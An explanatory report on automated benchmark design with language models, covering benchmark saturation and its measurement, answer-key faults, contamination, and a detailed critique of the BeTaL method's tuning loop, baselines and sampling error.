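# Automated benchmark design with language models, and whether generated benchmarks can keep pace with model progress

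## What a benchmark measures and how it saturates

A benchmark is a test used to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use them to judge when a model may need stronger safeguards. Once the best models all get about the same score, a benchmark no longer helps anyone choose between them, and writing a replacement by hand is slow and expensive. Since 2024 researchers have therefore used language models to design benchmarks, an approach called automated benchmark design. A model proposes a test, other models take it, and the first model revises the test based on their scores. Whether this approach can produce new tests as fast as old ones stop being useful depends partly on when a test counts as no longer useful, which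 is hard to define.

### Items, answer keys and scores

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question or task together with a way to score the response. The answer key is what the response is scored against. In MMLU, a large exam in academic and professional subjects, each item is a multiple-choice question and the key is a letter. In SWE-bench, the model is given a real bug report from an open-source Python project and has to repair the code. The key is a set of hidden tests that the repaired code must pass.

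Answer keys can be wrong, and their errors limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that software engineers had already screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. In one case the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose that name. A model that failed all of the roughly 82 faulty items and solved the rest of the 500 would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time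 was 80.9%.

The usual summary of a model's results is accuracy, the share of items it gets right. Accuracy carries an error because the items are a sample, and another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. For items marked right or wrong it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

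where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score covers the underlying one about 95% of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and two such models must differ by about 11 points before the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. On SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 items, the same formula asks for a gap of about 5 points. The best score there had risen by 6 points in half a year.

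Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, so two models that seem indistinguishable may be separable with more careful measurement. When both models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, which cancels out much of the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, pairing the results reduces the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to 8. Also averaging several answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

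The uncertainty in a benchmark score also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's exact questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about the population are more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population. For a generated benchmark, accuracy on the population is usually what matters, because the items are one sample from a process that could have produced thousands of others.

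### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty is how low a given model or group of models scores on it. An item that nine in ten models answer correctly is easy for that group, though it may have been hard for models two years earlier. Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measure it as the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the others. They used the results of 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU items. Item 496 had a correlation of 0.84, which means that models that did well on the other items tended to get it right and the rest tended to miss it. Items 55 and 374 had correlations that were near zero or negative, which means that models that were strong elsewhere did no better on them, or did worse. Such items are worth checking,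 because an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key could produce this result.

The same analysis shows how quickly a benchmark can become easy. MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, was designed to be harder and cleaner, with more wrong options per question and a round of expert review. Using results from 72 models from after June 2024, Jiang and colleagues found far fewer items with low or negative discrimination in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, so the cleaning had worked. But they also found that a substantial share of the items had already become very easy.

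Difficulty and discrimination are related, but they are different things to aim for. An item that every model gets right separates nobody, and neither does an item that every model gets wrong. This creates a tension in the advice that benchmark builders give each other. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend launching a benchmark on which frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%, on the grounds that one launched at 80% has no room left. They also pass on a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that even a threefold improvement would leave today's models at zero. Such a test would last, but on the day of its release it would rank nobody. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates item difficulty and model ability together and makes the trade-off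 more precise.)

### Fixed items, fresh items and leaked items

A static benchmark such as MMLU keeps its items fixed, while a dynamic benchmark revises or regenerates them over time, as LiveBench does with regular updates. Fresh items can be made harder as models improve. They also offer some defence against contamination, which occurs when benchmark items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data.

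OpenAI's audit gives a clear example of contamination. Given only the ID of one SWE-bench task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem description word for word, along with the exact fix the project's programmers had made. Every frontier model in the audit could do something similar for at least some tasks.

A copy of a benchmark item in training data can matter even when it is reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that match a benchmark item in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for 76% of the items in a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' filters for removing benchmark items mostly look for shared strings of text,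 and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these copies.

The team then trained models on data containing artificial near-copies of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The near-copies made up 4 in every 10,000 examples, roughly their rate in real training data. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items whose copies the models had never seen. In the team's wider experiments, gains from near-copies mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison test for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. If the result holds up, a dynamic benchmark that adds new items of the same kind would still overstate the ability of a model trained on near-copies of the old ones.

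### An index of saturation

By 2026 several frontier models scored above 90% on MMLU. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The missing scores may suggest that the benchmark is saturated, but a developer can also drop a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering. A firmer judgement requires the scores and a rule for interpreting them.

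Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues defined saturation in a study of 60 text benchmarks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable on it and their scores have reached an empirical ceiling. On LiveBench, the five best models in their data score within 1.1 points of each other, at around 79%. The researchers treat this as stagnation, since scores have stopped rising with about a fifth of the test still unsolved.

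To put a number on the bunching, the study takes the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and asks how many standard errors lie between them:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / n^0.5 )

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. If their scores are two standard errors apart, S is about 0.02. The study calls values of S from 0.9 upwards very high saturation, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, from 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

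The standard error here is unusual because it divides the variance by n^0.5 instead of n, the number of items, so a test of 400 items counts as though it had 20. If the top model scores 92% on those 400 items and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1636/20), or about 9 points. The 2-point gap is then 0.22 standard errors, and S is about 0.95, which is very high saturation. Dividing by 400 instead, with the same scores, lowers the standard error to about 2 points. The gap becomes 0.99 standard errors, and S is about 0.38, which is only moderate.

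Replacing √n with n raises S to the power √n in every case, so the change is greater for larger tests. The table shows the calculation redone with the full number of items for five benchmarks whose figures the study reports.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n (the study's index) | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
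| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five benchmarks change band. Their order is more stable than their labels, at least in these five rows, but headline counts are based on the labels.

Some discount is reasonable because benchmark questions often come in related groups, and ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller measured this effect on three benchmarks using results from Anthropic's models. Allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by about 3 on DROP, 1.9 on MGSM and 1.1 on RACE-H. The square-root rule would multiply it by roughly 10, 7 and 8. The index also compares models without pairing their answers item by item, presumably because leaderboards rarely publish the answers, and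 this widens the error further. Both the square-root rule and the unpaired comparison make a finding of saturation more likely.

The bands are conventions too. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, corresponds to an S of about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, has an R of 1.23, so by the study's own error estimate the gap between the first and fifth models on it is not statistically significant, although the study presents the benchmark as still discriminating well.

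Other researchers have nonetheless applied the index to seven writing benchmarks, with the same exponent and five bands, in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). This extension is questionable because Akhtar and colleagues designed their error estimate for accuracy-like scores on fixed test sets, and they warn that scores given by a judge need a separate estimate.

### Which benchmarks saturate

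With those reservations, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count includes stagnation below the ceiling, because the formula uses only the gap and its error, not how close the scores are to the ceiling. The scores come from the period of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, so some of the individual verdicts will be out of date.

Akhtar and colleagues also examined what saturated benchmarks have in common. Age is one of the two most consistent predictors. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age does predict saturation in a regression that includes all the properties. Once age is accounted for, a benchmark's popularity (counted in citations, or in appearances in developers' model reports) is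 no longer significantly linked to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that years of optimising against a fixed target push the top scores together. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The saturation rate is already high among young benchmarks, so a new test has only slightly better than even odds of remaining unsaturated for two years.

The other consistent predictor is the number of items. Larger tests are less saturated, partly by construction, because a larger n lowers S for any given gap. A larger test can still resolve smaller differences between models, but the finding is not evidence that adding more of the same easy questions would make a benchmark useful again once top models get nearly everything right.

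Several popular safeguards show no visible benefit against saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets saturate about as much as public ones, but the sample includes only four private benchmarks, so this result can rule out very little. The evidence on answer format is stronger, since it compares 28 multiple-choice benchmarks with 31 free-response benchmarks of similar ages, and it also shows no meaningful difference. Benchmarks built from templates, whose items repeat a fixed pattern with different contents, do not differ significantly from the rest either. That comparison matters for automated design because many generators are elaborate templates, but it includes only 14 templated benchmarks.

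Saturation seems to depend partly on who wrote the test items. Expert-curated tests are less saturated than others of comparable age, and the study cites ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had not saturated despite long exposure. Crowdsourced tests are more saturated in the raw figures, but they are also older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and authorship. Fully synthetic benchmarks, the type most relevant to this report, currently show low saturation, but they are also recent, so it is too early to credit the method.

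The study recommends regular updates to prolong a benchmark's life, but two of its own cases suggest that updating is not enough. LiveBench has the highest index in the table above, and LiveCodeBench, which also adds new problems over time, falls in the high band. Even unseen items restore discrimination only if they are hard in a way that separates the current top models.

### When saturation means success

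Saturation can also be good news. If a test is sound and the leading models all get nearly everything right, they have most likely learned to do what it tests. A school whose pupils all pass the multiplication test can move on to fractions instead of writing a harder multiplication test to spread them out. Akhtar and colleagues also allow for this, and treat saturation as a problem only when scores bunch together because the benchmark cannot measure real differences that remain between the models.

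Telling the two situations apart depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. High scores alone don't establish this. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 items from bAbI, an older benchmark, that are meant to test simple deduction. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, the model must say what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, the groups matched which animal was the correct answer. The models differed partly in which animal they tended to name, so a perfect score on such items would be weak evidence that a model can reason.

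A saturated test may also provide useful information beyond its scores. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions collected the full transcripts of models solving items that the best earlier models all got right. They had a judge model compare only the correct solutions, in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict how well each model would do on harder items. Across 16 models, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

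This method does not yet work everywhere, so the need for new benchmarks is still pressing. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 and could not reliably place them. The method is therefore a poor substitute for harder items when a new kind of model appears, which is when people most want to know what the model can do.

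### The parts of a design loop

Harder items can be written by hand, but Jiang and colleagues describe periodic manual updates to existing benchmarks as time-consuming and costly. The automated alternatives differ considerably in their details, but each has something adjustable, a way to score the result, and an optimiser that uses the score to guide the next adjustment.

A task generator is a program that produces items and their answers from a set of parameters. For example, it might produce multiplication problems, with the number of digits as its only parameter. The designer model, which is the language model running the search, looks for a setting at which a certain target model scores 50%. If it tries four digits and the target model scores 80%, the performance gap, the absolute difference between the intended score and the actual one, is 30 points. The designer model uses this result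 to choose a new setting, such as seven digits, and repeats the process until the gap is small. Instead of a single number, the designer model could adjust a list of topics, the wording of the questions, or the code of the whole program that builds the benchmark.

How well automated benchmark design works depends mostly on the choice of score. The performance gap is easy to compute because it requires only one target model, but it measures only difficulty. Scoring discrimination requires several models of different strength. Some of them should be held out of the search, because a test tuned to separate one group of models may fail to separate another. Construct validity is harder still to score because no simple formula measures it. If the score rewards only difficulty, the search can succeed by generating ambiguous questions with wrong answer keys, which lower every model's accuracy.

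## Tuning a task generator to a chosen difficulty

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, October 2025) introduced BeTaL, short for Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop. A large language model (LLM), the designer model, adjusts only the settings of a task generator that people have already written. The performance gap is the only score in the experiments. All nine researchers work at Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services and so has a commercial interest in the method working.

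### Environment design and optimisation by prompting

Part of the idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulated world that someone has to design. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start from an "underspecified environment", such as a maze without fixed wall positions, and let an algorithm fill in the rest. Two obvious methods work badly. Placing blocks at random rarely produces anything like a maze. An adversary that earns a reward whenever the learner fails can earn it by walling off the goal.

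Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the adversary for the difference between the two:

regret = U(second learner) − U(first learner)

Here U is the reward that each learner collects in the same maze. If the maze is impossible, both learners get nothing, and so does the adversary. The adversary gets a reward only for mazes that the second learner can solve and the first cannot.

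BeTaL keeps the open parameters but has no second learner. Its score, the performance gap, does not penalise impossible items. If three quarters of the items were unsolvable and the rest trivial, the benchmark would hit a 25% target exactly. BeTaL therefore depends on the generator to produce only solvable items with correct answers.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), a related method that inspired one of the baselines in the BeTaL experiments, stores the game levels a learner has already played and returns more often to those from which it seems to have most left to learn. It creates no new levels. More recently, *GenEnv* (2025) trained a simulator to produce tasks on which a language-model agent succeeds about half the time. These methods all adapt tasks to a learner during training. BeTaL does no training, so it can use commercial models whose internals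 are inaccessible.

The use of a language model as the optimiser comes from a separate paper, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). Yang, Wang and colleagues put earlier solutions and their scores into a prompt, asked a model for better ones, scored those, and repeated the process. They used this mainly to find good instructions for other models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best instruction found this way ("Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step") gave Google's PaLM 2-L an accuracy of 80.2%, against 71.8% for a well-known instruction written by people.

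The method did less well on large numerical problems. Yang's team also asked three models for the shortest route through a set of points. All three found the best route every time with 10 points, but none did with 50. At 50 points, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% too long and GPT-3.5's 133% too long, compared with 9.8% for a simple hand-written rule. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, found a similar pattern on engineering problems. Rounds of feedback made the models much more reliable, but reliability still fell as the number of variables grew. A benchmark designer has to set relatively few variables, from a handful to a dozen or more.

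### The loop, step by step

One task in the BeTaL experiments uses a square board with two particles. The generator places the particles, applies a series of moves and rotations to the board and the particles, and produces a question about where something ended up or which way it is facing. Because the generator carries out every action, it can compute the answer. The designer model controls 14 settings.

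| Setting | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Width of the board | 5 to 100 tiles |
| Particles that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge | on or off |
| Board moves, board rotates, particles move, particles rotate | on or off, four switches |
| Directions of movement, separately for board and particles | any of left, right, forward, backward |
| Angles of rotation, separately for board and particles | any of 0, 90, 180, 270, 360 degrees |
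| Number of board moves, board rotations, particle moves, particle rotations | 0 to 15 each |

These settings allow about two trillion combinations, so trying them all is out of the question. BeTaL searches them in rounds.

1. The designer model receives a description of the task, the list of settings and the target accuracy ρ. It replies with its reasoning and a value for every setting. In one published example with a target of 75%, Grok 4 chose a board 10 tiles wide, up to two board rotations, up to five particle moves and up to three particle rotations.
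2. A program checks the values. If one is out of range, such as a width of 120, the program asks the designer model again. If the error persists, the program moves the value into the allowed range, a step called projection.
3. The generator produces a small set of items with these settings, along with their answers. For the grid task there are 250 items.
4. The target model answers the items, and the program works out its accuracy ρ̂.
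5. The program adds a written summary of the settings and the resulting accuracy to the next prompt, and the designer model proposes new settings.
6. After the last round, the program returns the settings from the round i with the smallest performance gap, ĝᵢ = |ρ̂ᵢ − ρ|.

The output is a group of settings, so anyone with the generator can use them to produce as many new items as they like.

Items made with the same settings can differ greatly in difficulty. In the example item from Dsouza and colleagues, the board is 12 tiles wide with its centre at (0, 0). The board rotates by 270 degrees, the particles make three rotations in total, and particle P2 takes one step backward. The question is where the board is now. The answer is still (0, 0), because the board rotates about its own centre and nothing moved it.

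A question about P2 would have been harder. P2 starts at (−0.5, 5.5) facing south. The board's rotation moves it to (5.5, 0.5) and turns it west, its own rotation turns it north, and the step backward leaves it at (5.5, −0.5). An accuracy of 50% could therefore mean either that the model has an even chance on every item or that half the items are very easy for it and the other half are too hard, and the performance gap is the same in both cases.

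### The experiments and their baselines

In the second task, an arithmetic problem, the model receives two numbers and has to find a sequence of operations that turns the first into the second. Each operation uses the current number as both operands, so "add" doubles it and "multiply" squares it. The designer model chooses the range of the starting number, whether it is a whole number, the length of the sequence (5 to 10 operations), how often an operation may repeat, and which operations to use.

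The program checks an answer by carrying out its operations, so a shortcut counts as correct. In the published example, the model has to get from about 2.446 to 4.424. Three operations are enough (double, take the square root, double again), although the prompt asks the designer model for sequences of at least five. Sequence length therefore doesn't reliably control difficulty.

For the third task, the team built a generator around the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent. The model looks up and changes records in a database, and it passes if the final state of the database matches the state produced by a reference sequence of actions. The designer model sets the number of actions (1 to 6), passengers (1 to 3) and bags (0 to 3), along with five other settings, such as cabin class and whether the trip is a return. These settings allow only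 about 5,000 combinations.

Dsouza and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 as designers. The target model was always o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They aimed for accuracies of 25, 50, 75 and 90%, gave each search ten rounds, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They then generated new items from the best settings and again measured the gap between o4-mini's accuracy and the accuracy they had aimed for.

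The paper compares BeTaL with three other ways of choosing settings. Random search, which uses no designer model, picks settings at random half the time and otherwise makes slight changes to settings that have already come within 10 points of the target. In the other two methods, the designer model makes ten proposals without being shown any scores. One method then has o4-mini attempt items from each proposal and keeps the proposal with the smallest gap from the target. The other uses a small statistical model to predict the gaps instead. That model was fitted to only 100 examples per task, and for the airline task it explained just 17% of the variation.

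The table gives the average gap on new items in percentage points, with the 95% intervals from the paper. It leaves out the baseline with predicted gaps, whose results ranged from 9.7 to 33.8 points.

| Method | Designer | Arithmetic | Grid | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | none | 13.1 ± 11.6 | 8.4 ± 10.5 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |
| Best of ten, scored by o4-mini | GPT-5 | 11.7 ± 7.7 | 30.3 ± 42.8 | 20.8 ± 8.0 |
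| Best of ten, scored by o4-mini | Opus 4.1 | 18.9 ± 18.7 | 31.1 ± 43.3 | 10.0 ± 12.4 |
| Best of ten, scored by o4-mini | Grok 4 | 21.4 ± 11.1 | 29.8 ± 43.6 | 18.5 ± 7.7 |
| BeTaL | GPT-5 | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 13.2 ± 10.3 |
| BeTaL | Opus 4.1 | 11.8 ± 10.5 | 7.4 ± 5.5 | 7.7 ± 5.2 |
| BeTaL | Grok 4 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 5.0 ± 8.1 | 10.3 ± 12.4 |

For comparison, a designer that ignored the target and always produced a benchmark on which o4-mini scored 60% would miss the four targets by 35, 10, 15 and 30 points, an average of 22.5. BeTaL does much better than that on all three tasks, and its average gap is smaller than every baseline's, whichever designer it uses.

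The size of BeTaL's advantage is less clear. The paper describes a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines, but the advantage over random search is smaller. Averaged over the three designers, BeTaL's gap is about half that of random search on the airline task and about 30% smaller on the other two. The intervals overlap on every task, and some extend below zero, which is impossible for an absolute difference.

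The intervals may be wide because they are calculated from four values, one for each target accuracy, rather than from the three seeds. The paper says they use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which fits four values better than three. If so, the intervals mostly describe how much the gap varies between easy and hard targets, and give little information about how much the results would change if someone repeated the experiment.

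### What the feedback contributes

The team also tested whether a designer model could choose good settings from a single prompt. On the grid task, settings picked at random had an average gap of 25.4 points. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well, at 26.1, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 did worse, at 39.1 and 45.3. GPT-5's gap was larger than the average of 40 that a benchmark would have had if it were so easy that o4-mini got everything right. Opus did better on the other two tasks, with gaps of about 12 points on both, against 21 and 37 for random settings.

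Some of this failure comes from information missing from the prompts. The grid prompt specifies a test on which "an average language model" reaches the target accuracy, and does not mention o4-mini. The arithmetic prompt states that each operation takes one number, but does not explain how to add with only one number. In the published reasoning, GPT-5 assumes that "add" means plus one and "multiply" means times two. It then carefully works through an example and estimates an accuracy of about 25%, but for a different task from the one the generator produces.

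Difficulty is also hard to judge from the text of an item. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to label 1,443 questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard for human students. All the models struggled with the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, one of the most advanced, tended to underestimate their difficulty. Predicting difficulty for models poses a similar problem, because a question that is easy for the judge may not be easy for the test taker.

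Feedback can correct such mistakes even if the designer model never identifies their cause. Comparing BeTaL with the best-of-ten baseline that uses scores from o4-mini shows how much feedback helps, since both get the same number of proposals and the main difference is that the baseline's designer model isn't given the results. On the grid task, the baseline misses the target difficulty by about 30 points and BeTaL by about 6. In BeTaL's grid searches, the designer models generally started with large boards and many actions, then cut them back. To make the items easier, they reduced the board's actions first, sensibly, since everything on the board moves with it. On the airline task, Opus's first guesses were already fairly good, and feedback reduced its gap only from 10.0 to 7.7.

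The correction can also produce items that would be hard for the wrong reason. In one arithmetic search with a target of 25%, Grok 4 responded to o4-mini's 100% scores in the earlier rounds by proposing eight squarings in a row, which turns a starting number near 40 into one with about 411 digits. Each squaring can be done with either "multiply" or the separate power operation, so any of 256 different sequences would be correct, and finding one takes little searching. If these items turned out to be hard, it would be because of the size of the number, yet they would still score well on the performance gap.

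The experiments don't show whether the feedback has to go to a language model. The only baseline that searches without one is random search. Classical methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next, are much better than random search, and evidence from other fields suggests they would be strong competitors. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical methods were consistently better at tuning the training of small language models when the list of settings was fixed. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026) found the two approaches nearly level on 105 data sets. The best classical method was in the leading group on 71% of them, and the best method that used a language model on 75%. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) cites a study in which language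 models kept up with Bayesian optimisation only on problems with fewer than about a dozen variables, and the grid task has 14.

A language model may still do better in a search of only ten rounds, because it can guess from the start that a larger board is harder, whereas a classical method needs several rounds to learn this. But a person could supply the same knowledge by ordering the settings from easy to hard and letting a simple program move up or down the list. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, tried something similar when they adapted BeTaL to a different kind of benchmark. Their search used feedback but no language model, and came within 2.9 points of the target on average, compared with 11.5 and 13.6 for two methods without feedback. This is weak evidence because the target models were simulated too.

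### Sampling error in the search

BeTaL's gaps were larger on new items than during the search in eight of the nine combinations of task and designer. With GPT-5 as designer, the gap on the airline task rose from 5.3 points during the search to 13.2 on new items, and the gap on the grid task rose from 0.4 to 5.3.

An increase like this is expected because the search rounds were small, with 10 items for arithmetic, 30 for the airline task and 250 for the grid. At 50% accuracy, the standard errors are about 16, 9 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

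Choosing the best of ten rounds turns this error into a bias. Suppose the target accuracy is 50%, and a designer model proposes the same arithmetic settings in all ten rounds. Suppose also that o4-mini's true accuracy with those settings is 70%. It has about a 10% chance of getting exactly 5 of the 10 items right in any one round, and about a 66% chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. If it does, the reported gap would be zero even though the true gap is 20 points.

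The designer model also has to learn from these noisy scores. In one airline search with a target failure rate of 75%, two settings had both produced a failure rate of 70%. Claude Opus 4.1 cited these results and proposed a setting between the two to raise the rate slightly. There is little reason to expect an intermediate setting to give a higher rate. With 30 items, the 5-point gap to the target was also smaller than the standard error of about 8 points.

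Accuracy measured on new items also has sampling error. If that error is normally distributed, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. With 50 items and 50% accuracy, measured accuracy would therefore differ from the target by about 5.6 points on average, even if the generator's settings were perfect.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the gap to expect when a search round has hit the target exactly but the true accuracy remains uncertain:

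expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √( ρ(1 − ρ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where n₁ is the number of items in a search round and n₂ the number of new items. The estimate assumes that, before the search, all true accuracies near the target were equally likely. The table averages it over the four targets and compares it with BeTaL's results, averaged over the three designers.

| Task | Items per round | New items | Expected gap with perfect settings | Expected gap after an exact hit in the search | BeTaL's measured gap |
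|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 75 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Airline | 30 | 50 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| Grid | 250 | 500 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

Sampling error is enough to explain the whole gap on the arithmetic task and could account for much of the gap on the airline task. On the arithmetic task, more items per round would probably have reduced the gap, but better reasoning by the designer model could hardly have done so.

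The grid task's rounds, by contrast, were large enough to give fairly precise results. If the paper's intervals do describe variation between the four targets, GPT-5's grid result would be consistent with meeting three targets to within a point or two and missing the fourth by about 17. The search had seemed to hit every target, and sampling error can't explain a miss that large.

Reducing the standard error to 3 percentage points at 50% accuracy takes about 280 items per round. That is practical for short questions but takes a lot of computation for the airline task, where each item is a conversation with many steps. Retesting only the best three or four rounds on new items before choosing between them would take less.

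*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) takes this further by searching for settings that are hard for a model. It keeps a confidence interval for each setting and makes more attempts where it is still uncertain which settings are hardest. Spreading 20,000 attempts evenly produced more false alarms than QuickScope did with the same number, meaning settings that looked hard at first but were only moderately hard when re-tested. The method can't yet aim for a chosen accuracy such as 50%, because its statistical guarantees rely on averaging a score for each attempt, and the distance between a model's average accuracy and a target can't be written as an average of per-attempt scores.

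More items would not help if the score did not change with the settings. In an earlier experiment by Spivey and Huang, all 768 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, failed the format checks. Its accuracy would have been zero at any difficulty, so a designer model could not have used the score to adjust the settings. Spivey and Huang now measure separately how many answers have a valid format, and treat difficulty as undefined if fewer than 5% do.

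### Other models and other settings

Dsouza and colleagues tested whether benchmarks tuned on o4-mini were similarly difficult for two held-out models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models scored about the same as o4-mini on the airline task. Their accuracies were further from the targets on the other two tasks, but the benchmarks designed to be harder were still generally harder for them.

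The results suggest that settings that make a task harder for one model usually make it harder for another. The paper goes further and takes them as strong evidence that the benchmarks test fundamental abilities and do not exploit weaknesses specific to o4-mini. But settings that produce unwieldy numbers would also make a task harder for different models. When three models from different companies get about the same score, as in the airline result, the difficulty has transferred well, but the benchmark does little to tell the models apart.

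The team also asked whether a language model could draw up the list of settings itself. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed a new list for the airline task, and the researchers coded the feasible settings. Several of its additions concern the customer, who might be uncooperative, reveal information gradually, or hint at preferences without stating them. These seem like sensible things to vary in a test of customer service.

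With this list, BeTaL could come close to the harder targets, with gaps as low as 1.1 and 1.7 points. The gaps for easier targets were larger, reaching 24.4 points with GPT-5 as designer and 23.3 with Opus, compared with 15.6 and 13.3 for the list written by people. Neither list controlled difficulty well for easy targets, perhaps because o4-mini sometimes fails even the simplest airline requests. The people who write the generator therefore still do much of the design work, since they decide what can vary and by how much.

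### Goals and tasks that BeTaL has not tried

The paper lists difficulty, realism and diversity among the properties the loop could target, but its experiments cover only difficulty. Realism would need a separate score, and the published airline example suggests why it matters. The customer asks for a flight from New York to Detroit, but the reference actions search for one from Phoenix to Dallas on a different date. A note tells the model to follow the customer's request. The mismatch is probably harmless here, because a search does not change the database. A similar mismatch in a booking would cause a correct response to be marked wrong, and the loop would record the item as difficult.

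The loop also did not aim to discriminate between stronger and weaker models. Aiming for 50% accuracy leaves room for other models to score higher or lower, but it does not ensure that stronger models score higher. The loop would need a second target model in every round to do that, much as PAIRED has a second learner.

The target model was also weaker than the designers. Benchmark builders most need new tests for the strongest models, which may be as capable as any available designer. This might matter less for BeTaL than for other methods, because the designer model only chooses settings and never has to solve an item. But the allowed ranges for those settings limit how hard the items can become, and the experiments do not show how well the search works when the target is near that limit.

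Finally, all three tasks have a program that can work out or check the answer. Dsouza and colleagues acknowledge that such generators may not always exist. Without one, the designer model has to write the questions itself, and hitting a chosen difficulty becomes much harder. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Ask-E*, tested this with mathematics questions. A model first puts four trial questions to two other models and receives a summary of their answers. It then has to write a final question that exactly one of them will get right, so the task tests discrimination between models as well as difficulty.

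The best model tested succeeded in 44.9% of attempts across 190 pairs of models. Success was most common when a small model was paired with a large one, and least common when both were large. Pairs of large models most closely resemble the frontier, where a new benchmark has to separate strong models that are nearly equal.

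## Searching for topics and questions that models fail

When there is no task generator, a designer model can search over the questions themselves. AutoBencher, which a team at Stanford introduced in 2024, searches over topics. The designer model proposes short topic descriptions, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", writes questions on each, and uses a target model's scores to choose the next topics. Several later systems reuse AutoBencher's formulas or use it as a baseline.

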